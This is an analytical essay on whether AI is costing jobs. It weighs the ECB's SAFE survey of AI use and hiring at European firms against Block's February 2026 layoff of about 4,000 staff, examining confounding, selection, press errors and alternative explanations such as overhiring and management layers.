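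Forecasts are weaker evidence than actual changes in staff. Significant users were also more optimistic than non-users about sales and investment, and optimists may be quicker to call their firm's use of AI significant. Firms that answered consecutive SAFE rounds were right only 68% of the time about whether their turnover would grow faster than their staff numbers. Even so, the small last step is another reason to doubt that the extra controls alone reduced 21 points to four.

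### Two explanations for the same answers

A firm facing strong demand has work for new employees and money for new software, so it may hire people and expand its use of AI in the same quarter without either causing the other. Economists call this confounding, because a third factor, here strong demand, produces the link between the two. Lebastard and Sondermann held turnover and profitability fixed to remove some of this false link.

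But AI may also have brought in the orders, as it did at the bookkeeping business. If so, holding turnover fixed leaves out jobs that AI helped to create, a mistake known as over-controlling.

An invented group of 200 firms shows why the survey answers cannot separate the two.

| Firms | Number | Number that added staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI users with rising sales | 40 | 20 |
| AI users without rising sales | 60 | 6 |
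| Non-users with rising sales | 20 | 10 |
| Non-users without rising sales | 80 | 8 |

Of the 100 AI users, 26 added staff, compared with 18 of the 100 non-users. But among firms with rising sales, half of both users and non-users added staff, and among the other firms, a tenth of both did, so the gap disappears once sales are held fixed.

The answers in the table would be the same under two different explanations. If sales rose for reasons unrelated to AI, and prospering firms then adopted it, the true effect of AI on hiring is zero. If AI lifted sales at 20 firms where they would otherwise have been flat, it raised the chance of hiring by eight points, and the control has removed the whole effect.

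Other research makes it plausible that AI can raise sales. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a paper that classifies how organisations use AI, lists two such studies. In one, French firms that had adopted AI by 2018–2020 had higher sales and more employees. In the other, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Both results may also reflect the success of firms that were already doing well.

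SAFE gives less support to the idea that AI lowers a firm's costs and prices and so attracts customers. Significant users expected to raise their prices over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users. Ferrando and colleagues also found no general link between AI use and rising productivity, except in information technology and research. But they judged productivity by whether turnover had grown faster than staff numbers, so a firm that hired people to set up an AI system would have counted as less productive until the system brought in revenue.

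Controlling for investment and managers' outlook, like controlling for turnover, might remove part of AI's effect. Spending on AI is part of a firm's investment, and its managers may be confident about the outlook because of what they expect from AI. Lebastard and Sondermann's four-point estimate could therefore be too low. But it would be a safe minimum only if the controls captured everything that leads firms both to hire and to use AI heavily, and there is good evidence that they do not.

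### Which firms become heavy users?

In their June 2026 post on the ECB Blog, Chaloupka and colleagues compared firms that use AI intensively (SAFE's significant users) with firms that use it less. Intensive use was more common among AI users that were small, less than ten years old, or in high-tech services such as information and communication. Small firms are less likely to use AI at all, so intensive users could make up a larger share of small AI users even if intensive use were equally common among firms of all sizes.

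Lebastard and Sondermann controlled for sector but do not say how finely they divided the sectors. SAFE's standard division has only four: industry, construction, trade and services. It puts software companies in the same group as hotels.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of the significant users in services are technology or research companies, compared with 10% of the non-users. Suppose also that such companies are eight percentage points more likely to grow than other service firms, for reasons that are unrelated to their own use of AI and that the other controls don't account for. Significant users would then appear four points more likely to grow than non-users, even if AI had no effect on hiring.

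Heavy users also differ in ways that Lebastard and Sondermann did not control for. Chaloupka and colleagues found that heavy users were more likely to combine several sources of finance than other AI users of similar size and age in the same industry and country. A firm that can borrow from a bank can pay for both software and salaries. Skills probably matter in the same way, because a company that already employs good programmers will find it easier to use AI and to expand.

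Heavy users of AI also tend to think more of their peers are investing in it. When a firm's estimate of that share was ten percentage points higher, the firm was 1.9 points more likely to be a heavy user rather than an occasional or moderate one. That is a sizeable difference, since only about one in nine AI users is a heavy user. The link was strongest in information technology and professional services, where young and fast-growing firms are common. Chaloupka and colleagues interpret it as peer pressure, but firms that rely on AI may also pay more attention to what their competitors do with it.

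Chaloupka and colleagues also list employment growth among the reasons that intensive users give for adopting AI. This would be direct evidence that plans to expand lead firms to adopt AI, but employment growth was not among the five reasons that interviewers offered. Chaloupka and colleagues cite the March blog post for this claim, so it adds nothing to what Lebastard and Sondermann found.

American researchers have better evidence on selection, the tendency of certain kinds of firms to adopt a technology, because they can see what adopters were like beforehand. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) traces employment back to 1978 at the workplaces of firms that used AI, robots and other advanced technologies in 2016–2018. The workplaces of firms that later used AI or robots were already larger than others, and growing faster, decades before these technologies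 spread. Their lead in growth did not widen as the technologies spread. For robot users, it narrowed from 0.8% a year in 1978–1998 to 0.4% a year in 1999–2018.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the link exists more because growing firms adopt technology than because technology makes firms grow. They did not know when each firm had started using the technology, and only 3.2% of American firms used AI at the time, all of it older than today's chatbots. But the same pattern appears with generative AI. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied companies that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, early adopters were already hiring more people each month than other companies.

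One result in the March blog post fits this pattern. Firms that planned to invest in AI expected more growth in staff, but current use of AI made no marked difference to expectations. AI that a firm hasn't bought yet can't have affected its business, so firms that are about to expand may simply be more likely to plan to buy it. The firms may also expect to need extra people for their new systems.

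Selection can also make AI look worse for jobs than it is. Losing customers may lead a firm both to cut staff and to use AI to save on wages. Lebastard and Sondermann found lower hiring among firms that use AI to reduce labour costs, but some of those firms may have been in trouble already. The doubt about whether AI caused the hiring at significant users therefore also applies to whether it caused the cuts at these firms.

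### What one round of interviews leaves out

Interviewers asked about AI use and staff numbers in the same conversation, but not when the firm had started using AI. A firm that uses AI heavily may have started five years ago or in November. Growth could therefore have led firms to use AI, which economists call reverse causation. A logistics company that has just taken on 30 people may buy an AI help desk to answer their questions. A company with more work than its staff can handle may use AI until it finds recruits. New employees may also bring the habit of using AI from their last job.

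The survey also cannot measure how many jobs AI users' competitors lose. Suppose one of two rival firms, each with 20 employees, uses AI to win customers from the other and hires two people, while the other lets two go. Total employment is still 40, but a comparison between AI users and non-users would show a difference of four jobs. If the AI user needs only one new employee to do what two people did at its competitor, total employment falls to 39. The firms would give the same survey answers in both cases, with one reporting an increase and the other a decrease.

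Lebastard and Sondermann reduce this problem by controlling for turnover, which compares AI users with non-users whose sales moved in the same direction, rather than with the competitors that lost customers to them. But this control doesn't count the jobs those competitors lost. If a competitor goes out of business, it can't be interviewed, so the survey misses its lost jobs entirely. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a technology's effect on an industry can differ greatly from its effect on the firms that adopt it.

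A firm can also change whom it hires with little effect on its total headcount. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced quarterly hiring of technical staff from about 55 people to 39 at companies whose contract timing led them to adopt it early. The reduction was mainly in junior programmers. These companies employed about 8,000 people on average, so the drop in hiring amounted to less than 0.2% of the workforce each quarter, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in the total number of technical staff. The change would therefore not have shown up in answers to SAFE's question about employee numbers.

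The SAFE answers are now a year old. Chaloupka and colleagues found that nearly half of the firms without AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026, so many of the non-users in the comparison may have since started using it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that 44% of employed people in the ECB's consumer survey used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026, and around 18% used it daily. SAFE's results also don't cover tools released after mid-December 2025, and a tool that takes over whole tasks may affect hiring differently from one that helps an employee write an email.

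The ECB economists acknowledge some of these limits. Lebastard and Sondermann describe the effects on employment as "currently still positive" and say the longer-term impact is less clear, because AI has not yet significantly transformed production processes but probably will. Ferrando and colleagues call their results a snapshot, which cannot show longer-term shifts or the risk of displacement.

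These caveats are reasons not to treat the 4% as a forecast, but they don't address the direction of cause and effect in late 2025. Ferrando and colleagues are more careful about this, mostly writing that AI use is "associated with" employment growth, while Lebastard and Sondermann title their charts "Impact of AI use and investment". Yet one of Lebastard and Sondermann's explanations is that some firms may invest in AI to scale up output, which partly supports the opposite reading, that growth leads firms to use AI. A firm that had already decided to expand might have hired people even without AI.

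### How economists could find out

The ECB could get better evidence by following the same firms over time. Some firms answer several SAFE rounds in a row, so the ECB could repeat its question on AI use and see whether hiring picks up after a firm moves from moderate to significant use. Comparing each firm with its own past would remove the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a well-run personnel department.

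It would not remove a boom that happened to come before adoption. Raymond and Dillon show how misleading such a boom can be. In the companies they tracked, hiring of technical staff fell by 5.1% around the month the company bought Copilot, while the number of technical staff rose by 1.8%. The first result suggests that AI reduces employment and the second that it increases it, but neither reliably measures Copilot's effect. The adopters had recruited heavily in 2021 and then slowed down, so their hiring looked low compared with the boom, but most of the people they had recruited still worked there.

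A stronger design needs something that leads some firms to use AI earlier than others but has no other connection with their hiring. Raymond and Dillon found this in the contract review dates of 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A large company's lawyers, security staff and buyers must approve new software, and they are easiest to bring together when an existing contract is due for review. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses, so the dates are unlikely to reflect which companies were about to grow.

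A year after their scheduled review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff per month. For most companies, the review didn't change whether they bought Copilot, so Raymond and Dillon scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those that bought it because of the review. They estimate that quarterly technical hiring at those companies fell by 29%, with no increase in departures. As a check, they looked at reviews held before Copilot existed and at the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants, and found no effect in either case.

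This does not refute the March blog post. Raymond and Dillon studied one coding tool at very large companies, most of them American, while Lebastard and Sondermann's result comes mainly from small European firms and covers every kind of AI. But in Raymond and Dillon's study, a good research design changed the answer, even for companies whose headcount figures would have suggested that AI was creating jobs.

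*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, describes an experiment in SAFE that gave randomly chosen firms information about competitors, which led them to plan more AI investment. Because the information caused this increase, rather than the firms' own growth, economists could check in later rounds whether the informed firms also hired more.

The effect would almost certainly be too small to detect. The experiment has 3,300 firms, about 1,650 in each half, so the shares that grow could easily differ by one or two percentage points by chance. If the information led one firm in 20 to become a significant user of AI, and significant use raised the chance of growth by four points, the halves would differ by only 0.2 points.

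An experiment would have to change firms' use of AI much more than that. Chaloupka and colleagues suggest that governments could offer small and medium-sized firms AI training and subsidised advice. If a government had more applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, economists could later compare the headcounts of the winners and losers.

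## What did Block cut, and what reasons have been given?

Block began in 2009 as Square, which gave small shops an easy way to take card payments. Square is now one of several businesses in the group. The largest is Cash App, which people use to send money, receive their wages, borrow and buy bitcoin. Block also owns Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, the music service Tidal, and two bitcoin businesses, Bitkey and Proto. In 2025 Cash App earned a gross profit of $6.34 billion and Square $3.94 billion. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service. Block calculates it before subtracting expenses such as product development, marketing and losses on unpaid loans.

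### The announcement of 26 February 2026

Over 4,000 of Block's more than 10,000 employees were to leave or enter consultation, the talks with staff that some countries require before layoffs. Block told the American stock market regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that it expected to complete the cut by the end of June and spend $450–500 million on it, mostly on severance and notice pay. In the notice itself, Block described the aim as aligning its organisation with "our operating model and strategic priorities", and mentioned AI only among the risks. That is probably just legal caution, since Block attached Dorsey's letter to the notice, and the letter gives AI as the reason.

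Dorsey also explained the decision in a note to staff, which he posted on X. He wrote that Block's AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", made a new way of working possible, and he denied that the company was in trouble (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, told the journalist Sheryl Estrada that management had also considered a series of smaller cuts but chose a single large one partly for the sake of morale (2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*).

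The accounts support Dorsey's statement that Block was not in trouble. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Block reported a gross profit of $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier, and an operating profit of $485 million, up from $13 million. It spent $2.3 billion buying back its own shares in 2025. For 2026 it forecast 18% growth in gross profit and 54% growth in adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs and some other items. Part of the higher profit would come from the layoffs themselves, since Ahuja told investors that the forecast reflected "a smaller cost structure".

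Block's shares closed at $54.53 that day and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). During trading on the Friday they were up nearly 18%, at about $64. That was roughly their price in November 2025, after a disappointing quarterly report sent them down from $70.94 to $64.10, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block sees nearly $2 billion in bitcoin revenue in Q3* (The Block, a news site unrelated to the company). Investors evidently expected the cut to raise profits, but a smaller payroll does that whether the departing employees had lost their work to AI or had never had enough to do.

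### What supports the AI explanation?

Block had been building AI tools for two years before the layoffs. The best known is Goose, an AI agent that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as writing code or drafting emails. Block started work on it in early 2024 and released it to the public in January 2025. By August 2025, Dorsey was telling analysts that nearly everyone at the company used it, according to American Banker's *How 'goose' is adding juice to Block's earnings*.

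On the day of the announcement, Ahuja told investors that each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code, the code that runs live products, than in September. She told Estrada that one team had used the tools to build a model for judging lending risk in a fraction of the three months such work used to take.

A 40% gain in code shipped per engineer could not have made 4,000 people unnecessary. It would let a company ship the same amount of code with about 29% fewer engineers. To do the same work with 6,000 people instead of 10,000, Block would have needed a gain of about 67% in every department, not just engineering. It was also planning to grow. Ahuja told investors that some of Block's automation was nearly complete and some was at an earlier stage, so the company was partly counting on future gains.

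Ahuja's main evidence against the charge of overstaffing was gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the workforce grew to around 13,000. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's forecast implied about $2 million for 2026.

The last figure is weak evidence about AI, because the layoffs themselves produce most of the increase. The table uses round staff numbers and assumes that Block would have earned the same gross profit without the cut.

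| | Gross profit ($ billion) | Employees | Gross profit per employee ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.36 | 10,000 | 1.04 |
| 2026 forecast, with the cut | 12.20 | 6,000 | 2.03 |
| 2026 forecast, without the cut | 12.20 | 10,000 | 1.22 |

The increase from $750,000 to $1 million is better evidence because it came before the cut. But gross profit grew by only 17% in 2025, so a shrinking workforce must have accounted for much of that increase too. A lot of the growth in gross profit came from lending. In the fourth quarter, the part of the business that includes Cash App's loans contributed $384 million of the $561 million year-on-year increase. Lending can expand quickly without many more employees, and gross profit includes the income from loans but not the losses when customers fail to repay. AI may have helped, as Ahuja's example of the risk model suggests. In a second article,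 *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*, Estrada (2026) also pointed to market conditions, new products and cost management as influences on the measure.

### Did Block simply have too many people?

Block grew from a few thousand employees in 2019 to 13,000 in late 2023. Dorsey said at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Baller Alert, *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Ahuja's statement that gross profit per employee had barely changed, because it should have fallen if the workforce had grown much faster than the business.

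Even constant gross profit per employee would not show that Block needed everyone it hired. A payments company can often serve more customers with the same software, so this figure should rise as the company grows. Block's did not rise until 2024, which could mean that it spent the gains from its growth on extra staff.

After the February announcement, Dorsey conceded on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID", partly because it had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. He argued that blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity", since Block had also moved into lending, banking and instalment payments, which need their own staff. Ahuja was firmer, telling Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat."

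Block had been cutting jobs before it gave AI as the reason. Baller Alert puts the earlier rounds at about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) also reports smaller cuts, often connected with annual performance reviews. At an investor event in November 2025, three months before the big cut, Block (2025) named "functionalization", which meant reorganising the company by type of work, such as engineering or design, instead of by product, as a key driver of its efficiency gains since 2022. Executives said they saw room for further savings.

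These earlier cuts show that management thought Block had too many people and could find savings without AI. But they also mean that some of the surplus from the pandemic had gone by February 2026, when the workforce was already about 3,000 below its peak. If overhiring was the main reason for laying off 4,000 more people, Block must still have been heavily overstaffed after two years of layoffs.

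Ahuja described the February cut as the result of "a two-year journey", not a sudden decision. But Estrada (2026) reported in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* that Block had hired Debbie O'Brien, a developer based in Spain, only weeks earlier to work on Goose and help other programmers use AI. Her hiring suggests that management settled the size of the cut, or the list of names, quite late, though one case is weak evidence because recruiters at a large company may not know about planned layoffs.

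### The share price and bitcoin

Block's weak share price gave management another reason to cut costs. The company's Australian-listed shares had fallen 28% over the previous 12 months, while the main Australian index had risen 11% (Stewart, 2026, *Block Q4 2025 earnings*). Bloomberg says Block's restructuring began in 2024 and links it to the lagging share price. Ahuja denied that the February cut was a reaction to market pressure and said Block had acted "from a position of strength".

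Investor pressure could explain why Block wanted to spend less on staff in early 2026, but not how the company expected to manage with 6,000 people. Management may have both wanted higher profits to raise the share price and believed that AI made a cut of this size safe.

Bitcoin is a weaker explanation for the layoffs than its share of Block's revenue suggests. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it brought in $1.98 billion of the company's $6.25 billion in revenue, or 32%, but only $118 million in gross profit, about 4% of the total. The shares differ because Block counts the whole price of bitcoin sold through Cash App as revenue, then has to pay for the bitcoin. Gross profit from bitcoin was 10% higher than a year earlier.

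Block also owns bitcoin as an investment, and a fall in its value reduced the company's pre-tax profit by $234 million that quarter. This lowered net profit to $116 million but did not leave Block short of money for salaries, because only the value of an asset had changed. Later results suggest Block does not depend much on bitcoin. In the second quarter of 2026, its gross profit from bitcoin fell 31% to $72 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026), while its total gross profit rose 25%.

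### A company with fewer managers

In early December 2026, Dorsey put more emphasis on management structure. According to *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, he attributed the 4,000 layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, and described a model with fewer bosses. His February note had already mentioned "flatter teams".

Dorsey's plans connect removing layers of management to AI, though it could be a rival explanation for the cuts because a company can do it without AI. Much of a middle manager's job is to find out what several teams are doing, tell senior managers, and pass decisions back down. In the February letter, Dorsey listed four things Block would now concentrate on building, including "an intelligence model to fully orchestrate the company's operations". In May, in a letter that accompanied Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the first-quarter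 results, he added that Block's remote working leaves a record of decisions, code and designs that AI can read. If an AI system can answer an engineer's question about another team's plans, the engineer doesn't need to go through two managers.

At a conference in October, Ahuja predicted that companies' organisation charts would come to include AI agents, which employees would have to train and supply with information (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

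If this was the main reason for the cut, it matters whether AI was already doing the managers' coordinating work when they left, and figures on how much code engineers ship are largely irrelevant. In February, the orchestrating system was still on Block's list of things to build. The company may have had simpler tools that did part of the job, but it was at least partly relying on software it did not yet have when it cut these people.

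### What happened after the cut?

Block's gross profit was 27% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, 25% higher in the second and 22% higher in the third. Block still had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter because it recorded $852 million in charges for the restructuring and legal cases.

The company also reported more output from its engineers. Dorsey wrote in the May letter that by mid-April each was making over 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. An AI system called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with a person giving only the final approval. In his next letter, which Pulse 2.0 quoted, Dorsey wrote that in June AI agents "helped write and review nearly all of our production code changes". "Helped" could mean anything from writing a whole feature to suggesting one line, so people may still have been doing much of the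 work.

Layoffs can raise output per engineer without AI if the people who leave were contributing less than those who stay. But that effect is probably too small to explain the April figure. If Block let 40% of its engineers go, and none of them had ever changed a line of code, the remaining 60% would make the same total number of changes as before, or 1.67 times as many per person. To reach 2.5 times, they would have to make about 50% more changes in total than the larger workforce did in January.

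This is the best public evidence that AI made a real difference at Block, though it has limits. Block did not say in the letter how many engineers had left, and a much deeper cut in engineering would change the calculation. The number of changes also doesn't show how much each one was worth. AI agents may split a job into several small changes that a programmer would have made as one. Splitting work this way could also exaggerate another improvement Dorsey reported, a fall of over 70% within a year in the rate of incidents after a code change. He credited that fall partly to AI and partly to a wider effort on reliability.

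In the first quarter, Block's adjusted spending on product development was 9% lower than a year earlier. Staff costs fell, while higher bills for software and cloud computing offset part of the saving, as one would expect if software was replacing some employees. But the company was also hiring. Ahuja had said in March that there was no hard cap on headcount and that Block would recruit in sales and AI engineering. Block expanded its field sales team in the United States and abroad in the first quarter.

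At the second-quarter results in August, Dorsey called the speed of Block's product releases "the biggest proof point" for the reorganisation, according to PYMNTS's *Block's AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results*. His example was Buzz, a platform on which employees and AI agents work together, and which has "a very small team". It is easier to keep a team small on a new product than on an old one, because a new product has no existing customers or old code to look after.

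In the third quarter, adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to lending by Cash App, but the layoffs probably contributed a large share. Block expects them to save $800–900 million a year, according to Baller Alert, or $200–225 million a quarter. If the full saving had taken effect by then, it would equal about half of the $443 million increase. Rapid lending also brings losses, which may take time to appear in full. Block's losses on loans and payments rose 66% from a year earlier, while new consumer loans grew 40%.

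On 4 November, the day after those results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. The details are second-hand, from an internal message that Business Insider reviewed and Baller Alert summarised. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. Block did not disclose how many people would lose their jobs and declined to comment. In February, Dorsey had defended the single large cut by writing that repeated rounds were "destructive to morale, to focus" and to trust.

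The message did not mention AI, but it referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving employees to more complex work. This comes closer to describing displacement than anything in the February letter, because it links particular departments to a particular kind of work. The tools may have improved since February, or Block may simply have found that it could cut further, as it had in 2024 and 2025.

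### Why good results fit both explanations

Two hypothetical companies each have ten customer support workers, who together resolve 1,000 cases a week. At the first, an AI tool learns to resolve 400 of the cases, and six people can handle the rest. The second has no such tool but is overstaffed, and six workers could handle all 1,000 cases. Each company dismisses four people. Both still resolve 1,000 cases a week with a smaller wage bill, and their accounts look the same. Cases per employee have risen by two-thirds at each company, and each chief executive can cite the increase as proof that the decision was right.

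Block's results since February suggest that it didn't need all 10,000 people to keep growing, at least in the short run, but they don't show why. Even the short-run results may be misleading, because customers keep using a payment app for some time after the team that improves it has shrunk. Estrada reported that on the day of the announcement, the Morningstar analyst Brett Horn called the long-term impact of the cuts and the bet on AI uncertain.

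Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have to take on more work in the near term. This counts against the simplest version of each explanation. If AI had already taken over the work of the 4,000, or if they had been doing nothing useful, there would have been little extra work.

Block's internal records could make it much easier to distinguish between the explanations. The most useful records would compare departments, because Block's overall figures combine engineers with support staff, managers and lawyers.

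| What to look at | If AI took over the work | If Block had too many staff | If it had too many managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cuts were deepest | Departments where AI was already doing the most work | Departments that grew most in the pandemic or duplicated each other | Middle management in all departments |
| Workload before the cut | People's share of the work was falling as AI's share rose | People had spare time even without AI | Teams waited for approvals and information |
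| Who does the work now | AI, with people checking it | The remaining staff, without much strain | Teams decide for themselves |
| What would happen without the AI tools | Work would pile up quickly | Little would change | Little would change, unless AI now does the coordinating |

Some of this evidence must already exist. Ahuja told Estrada that no percentage target came from the top and that leaders across the company planned the cuts in their own areas. She said they followed three principles, which were to keep Block's platforms reliable, meet its legal and risk obligations, and still be able to deliver the products it had planned. All three concern what Block had to preserve, and a manager could apply them in the same way at a company that used no AI. The plans themselves may contain more specific evidence. For example, it would strongly support Dorsey's account if the customer support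 plan listed the types of request that AI was already resolving and the number of people who used to handle them. If the plan listed only a smaller team and a lower budget, the argument that AI explains the cuts would depend mainly on the engineers.

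## Does the survey count against the claim that AI cost Block's workers their jobs?

The survey counts only slightly against the claim. Lebastard and Sondermann's results are a reason to doubt that AI was shrinking companies in general, and so to doubt that Block was typical. But they are weak evidence about why one American company cut 4,000 jobs ten weeks after the survey's last interview. Some journalists nevertheless presented the survey as a rebuttal of Block's account, and many readers came across it that way.

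### How the press reported the survey

Reuters and AFP covered the March blog post on the day it appeared, and neither focused on Block. The Reuters story, which RTÉ ran, does not mention the company. It keeps Lebastard and Sondermann's qualification that heavy AI users hire "on average", and adds that more than a quarter of German firms in the ifo Institute's survey expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. AFP led with the finding that AI users and non-users did not differ overall in creating or cutting jobs. The Cyprus Mail reported that there was no clear evidence yet of AI replacing workers.

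The mistakes in this coverage were mostly small. Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026), a version of the AFP story, and The Brussels Times both give the number of firms as 3,500. The ECB made that error itself, and eNCA's version of the AFP story has the corrected number.

Martindale's article on Tom's Hardware opened with Block and departed further from the post.

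| In the coverage | Where | In the March blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that "invest in the AI industry" are 2% more likely to be hiring | Tom's Hardware | The 2% is for firms that invest in AI technology for their own use |
| Heavy AI users are "the largest job creators" | Tom's Hardware | Heavy users were more likely to add staff; the post has no count of jobs |
| Firms are "certainly hiring for AI-related R&D" | Tom's Hardware | Many recruits are "likely" to be highly skilled, but the survey alone cannot show who they are |
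| ECB economists claim that companies would be adding staff if AI were making them more productive | Tom's Hardware | No such claim |
| Heavy AI users are more likely to hire "in the long term" | The Brussels Times | The result is for one quarter of 2025, and the longer-term effect is "less clear" |

Martindale's mistake about investment changes which firms the result describes. The group in the post includes a bakery chain that buys software to forecast demand, while Martindale's group would include a pension fund that owns shares in a chipmaker.

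Martindale's omissions matter more to the argument about Block. He quoted Lebastard and Sondermann's sentence attributing the growth in staff to firms using AI for research and innovation. He left out their findings, reported in the same paragraph, that AI made no difference to employment at large firms and that firms using AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Both findings are relevant to Block, a large company that said AI let it manage with fewer people.

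He is also inconsistent about productivity. He suggests that heavy AI users hire more people because their productivity is rising, but later cites surveys in which over 80% of such companies had seen little or no productivity gain. If AI raises productivity so little, it doesn't explain the hiring or the layoffs well, and heavy users must have been growing for some other reason.

In a June 2026 analysis of American employment, reposted by the transatlantic business group EACCNY, ECB economists later cited the finding only for the link between heavy AI use or investment and a greater likelihood of hiring.

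### The argument in steps

Martindale does not set out his argument in full, but it needs these steps:

- Firms that use AI heavily tend to add staff.
- Block uses AI heavily.
- AI is therefore probably not the reason Block cut its staff.

Both premises are reasonable. In late 2025, the share of significant AI users that had added staff exceeded the share that had lost staff by 25 percentage points, according to Ferrando and colleagues. Block would almost certainly have called its AI use significant, which is all a firm has to do to count as a significant user in SAFE. Estrada's account of Debbie O'Brien's time on the Goose team mentions tools that produced release notes and videos in minutes, and a system that let people order food through ChatGPT and pay through Block.

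The survey found that AI-using firms hire more, but it doesn't follow that AI didn't cost Block's workers their jobs. Most patients who take penicillin are better off for it, but a doctor will still suspect the drug if one of them gets a rash.

Martindale could use the same average against any company, whatever its records show about who does the work. His article mentions Salesforce, a software company that cut 4,000 customer support jobs after its chief executive suggested that AI was doing close to half of the work. Salesforce's records of support cases could confirm or refute that specific claim, but the hiring decisions of European firms could not.

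### Why a shrinking AI user is no anomaly

In the earlier example, which used invented shares, 24 of every 100 heavy AI users added staff, 64 stayed level and 12 shrank, so it would not be surprising to find a shrinking firm in this group. A cut of 40% would be much rarer, but it would also be rare among overstaffed companies, so its rarity does not count against AI as the cause any more than it counts against overstaffing.

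In the example, 15 of every 100 non-users shrank, compared with 12 of every 100 AI users. That difference could help somewhat in predicting which firms will shrink. But Block has already shrunk, and the question is why. To answer that from a survey, we would at least need to know how many of the 12 AI users shrank because of AI, and SAFE's interviewers did not ask.

The number could be anything from none to all 12. Suppose that without AI, 15 of the 100 heavy users would have shrunk, the same share as among non-users. AI might have kept some of those 15 from shrinking, perhaps by helping them win customers, while causing others to shrink by taking over their employees' work.

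| Among 100 heavy AI users | AI causes no cuts | AI causes some cuts | AI causes most cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have shrunk without AI | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Saved from shrinking by AI | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Shrink because of AI | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total that shrink | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A survey would find the same 12 shrinking firms in each case. In the last column, most chief executives who gave AI as the reason for job cuts would be right, even though heavy AI users shrink less often than non-users.

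The last column is harder to believe than the others. For AI to cause 10 of the 12 cuts, it would also have to prevent cuts at 13 of the 15 firms that would otherwise have shrunk, and few technologies have such strong effects in both directions. The survey therefore gives Martindale some support by making it less likely that AI was causing cuts at a large share of heavy users. The support is weaker if heavy users were healthier than other firms to begin with. If only eight of them would have shrunk without AI, AI could cause the same 10 cuts while preventing cuts at six firms.

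### Which firms in the survey does Block resemble?

The survey's positive result comes from small firms. AI was neutral for employment at large firms, which SAFE defines as those with 250 or more employees, and Block had about 10,000. The premise that heavy AI users tend to add staff may therefore not hold for companies of Block's size.

Block probably most resembles the surveyed firms that used AI to cut labour costs. Dorsey wrote that a "significantly smaller team" could do more with Block's tools, and Ahuja told investors to expect lower costs. Block's size fits too, because Ferrando and colleagues found that large and medium-sized firms attach more importance to reducing personnel costs than smaller ones do.

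But the match is imperfect. Firms in information technology and research, which, like Block, employ many programmers, put much less emphasis on personnel costs than firms in other sectors. Companies listed on a stock exchange, as Block is, also mentioned personnel costs less often than most others. Research and innovation made up 26% of listed companies' answers, twice the average, though SAFE's sample has only around 50 such firms.

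Placing Block among the cost-cutting firms also risks circular reasoning, because the main grounds for doing so are that it cut its staff and gave AI as the reason, and Martindale disputes that reason. If Block was really correcting years of overhiring, it may not belong in that group, so the result for cost-cutting firms cannot confirm Dorsey's account. The survey does show that AI use and staff losses went together at some firms, a combination that Martindale treats as improbable.

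Block might not have qualified for SAFE even if it had been European. The survey excludes financial companies, and Block lends money, processes payments and accepts wage deposits. A statistician could class it as a financial company or a software company, depending on which activity they gave the most weight.

### An American company in 2026

Block is based in San Francisco and also operates in Canada, Australia, Japan and parts of Europe, according to Fortune. Lebastard and Sondermann caution against comparing studies of Europe with studies of the United States, because the two regions differ significantly in how much they invest in AI and in when and how widely they have adopted it. Ferrando and colleagues report that digital investment made up about 13% of all investment in the euro area in 2025, compared with 27% in the United States.

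Employment law may also make the same effect of AI look different in Europe and the United States. A European firm that reduces staff by waiting for people to leave would report unchanged staff numbers to SAFE if nobody left that quarter, while an American company with the same software could announce layoffs immediately.

The link between AI use and hiring also appears in the United States. An analysis of 21,559 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs, described in TechRepublic's *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, found that those investing heavily and consistently in AI were hiring more. The survey's focus on European firms is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to set it aside.

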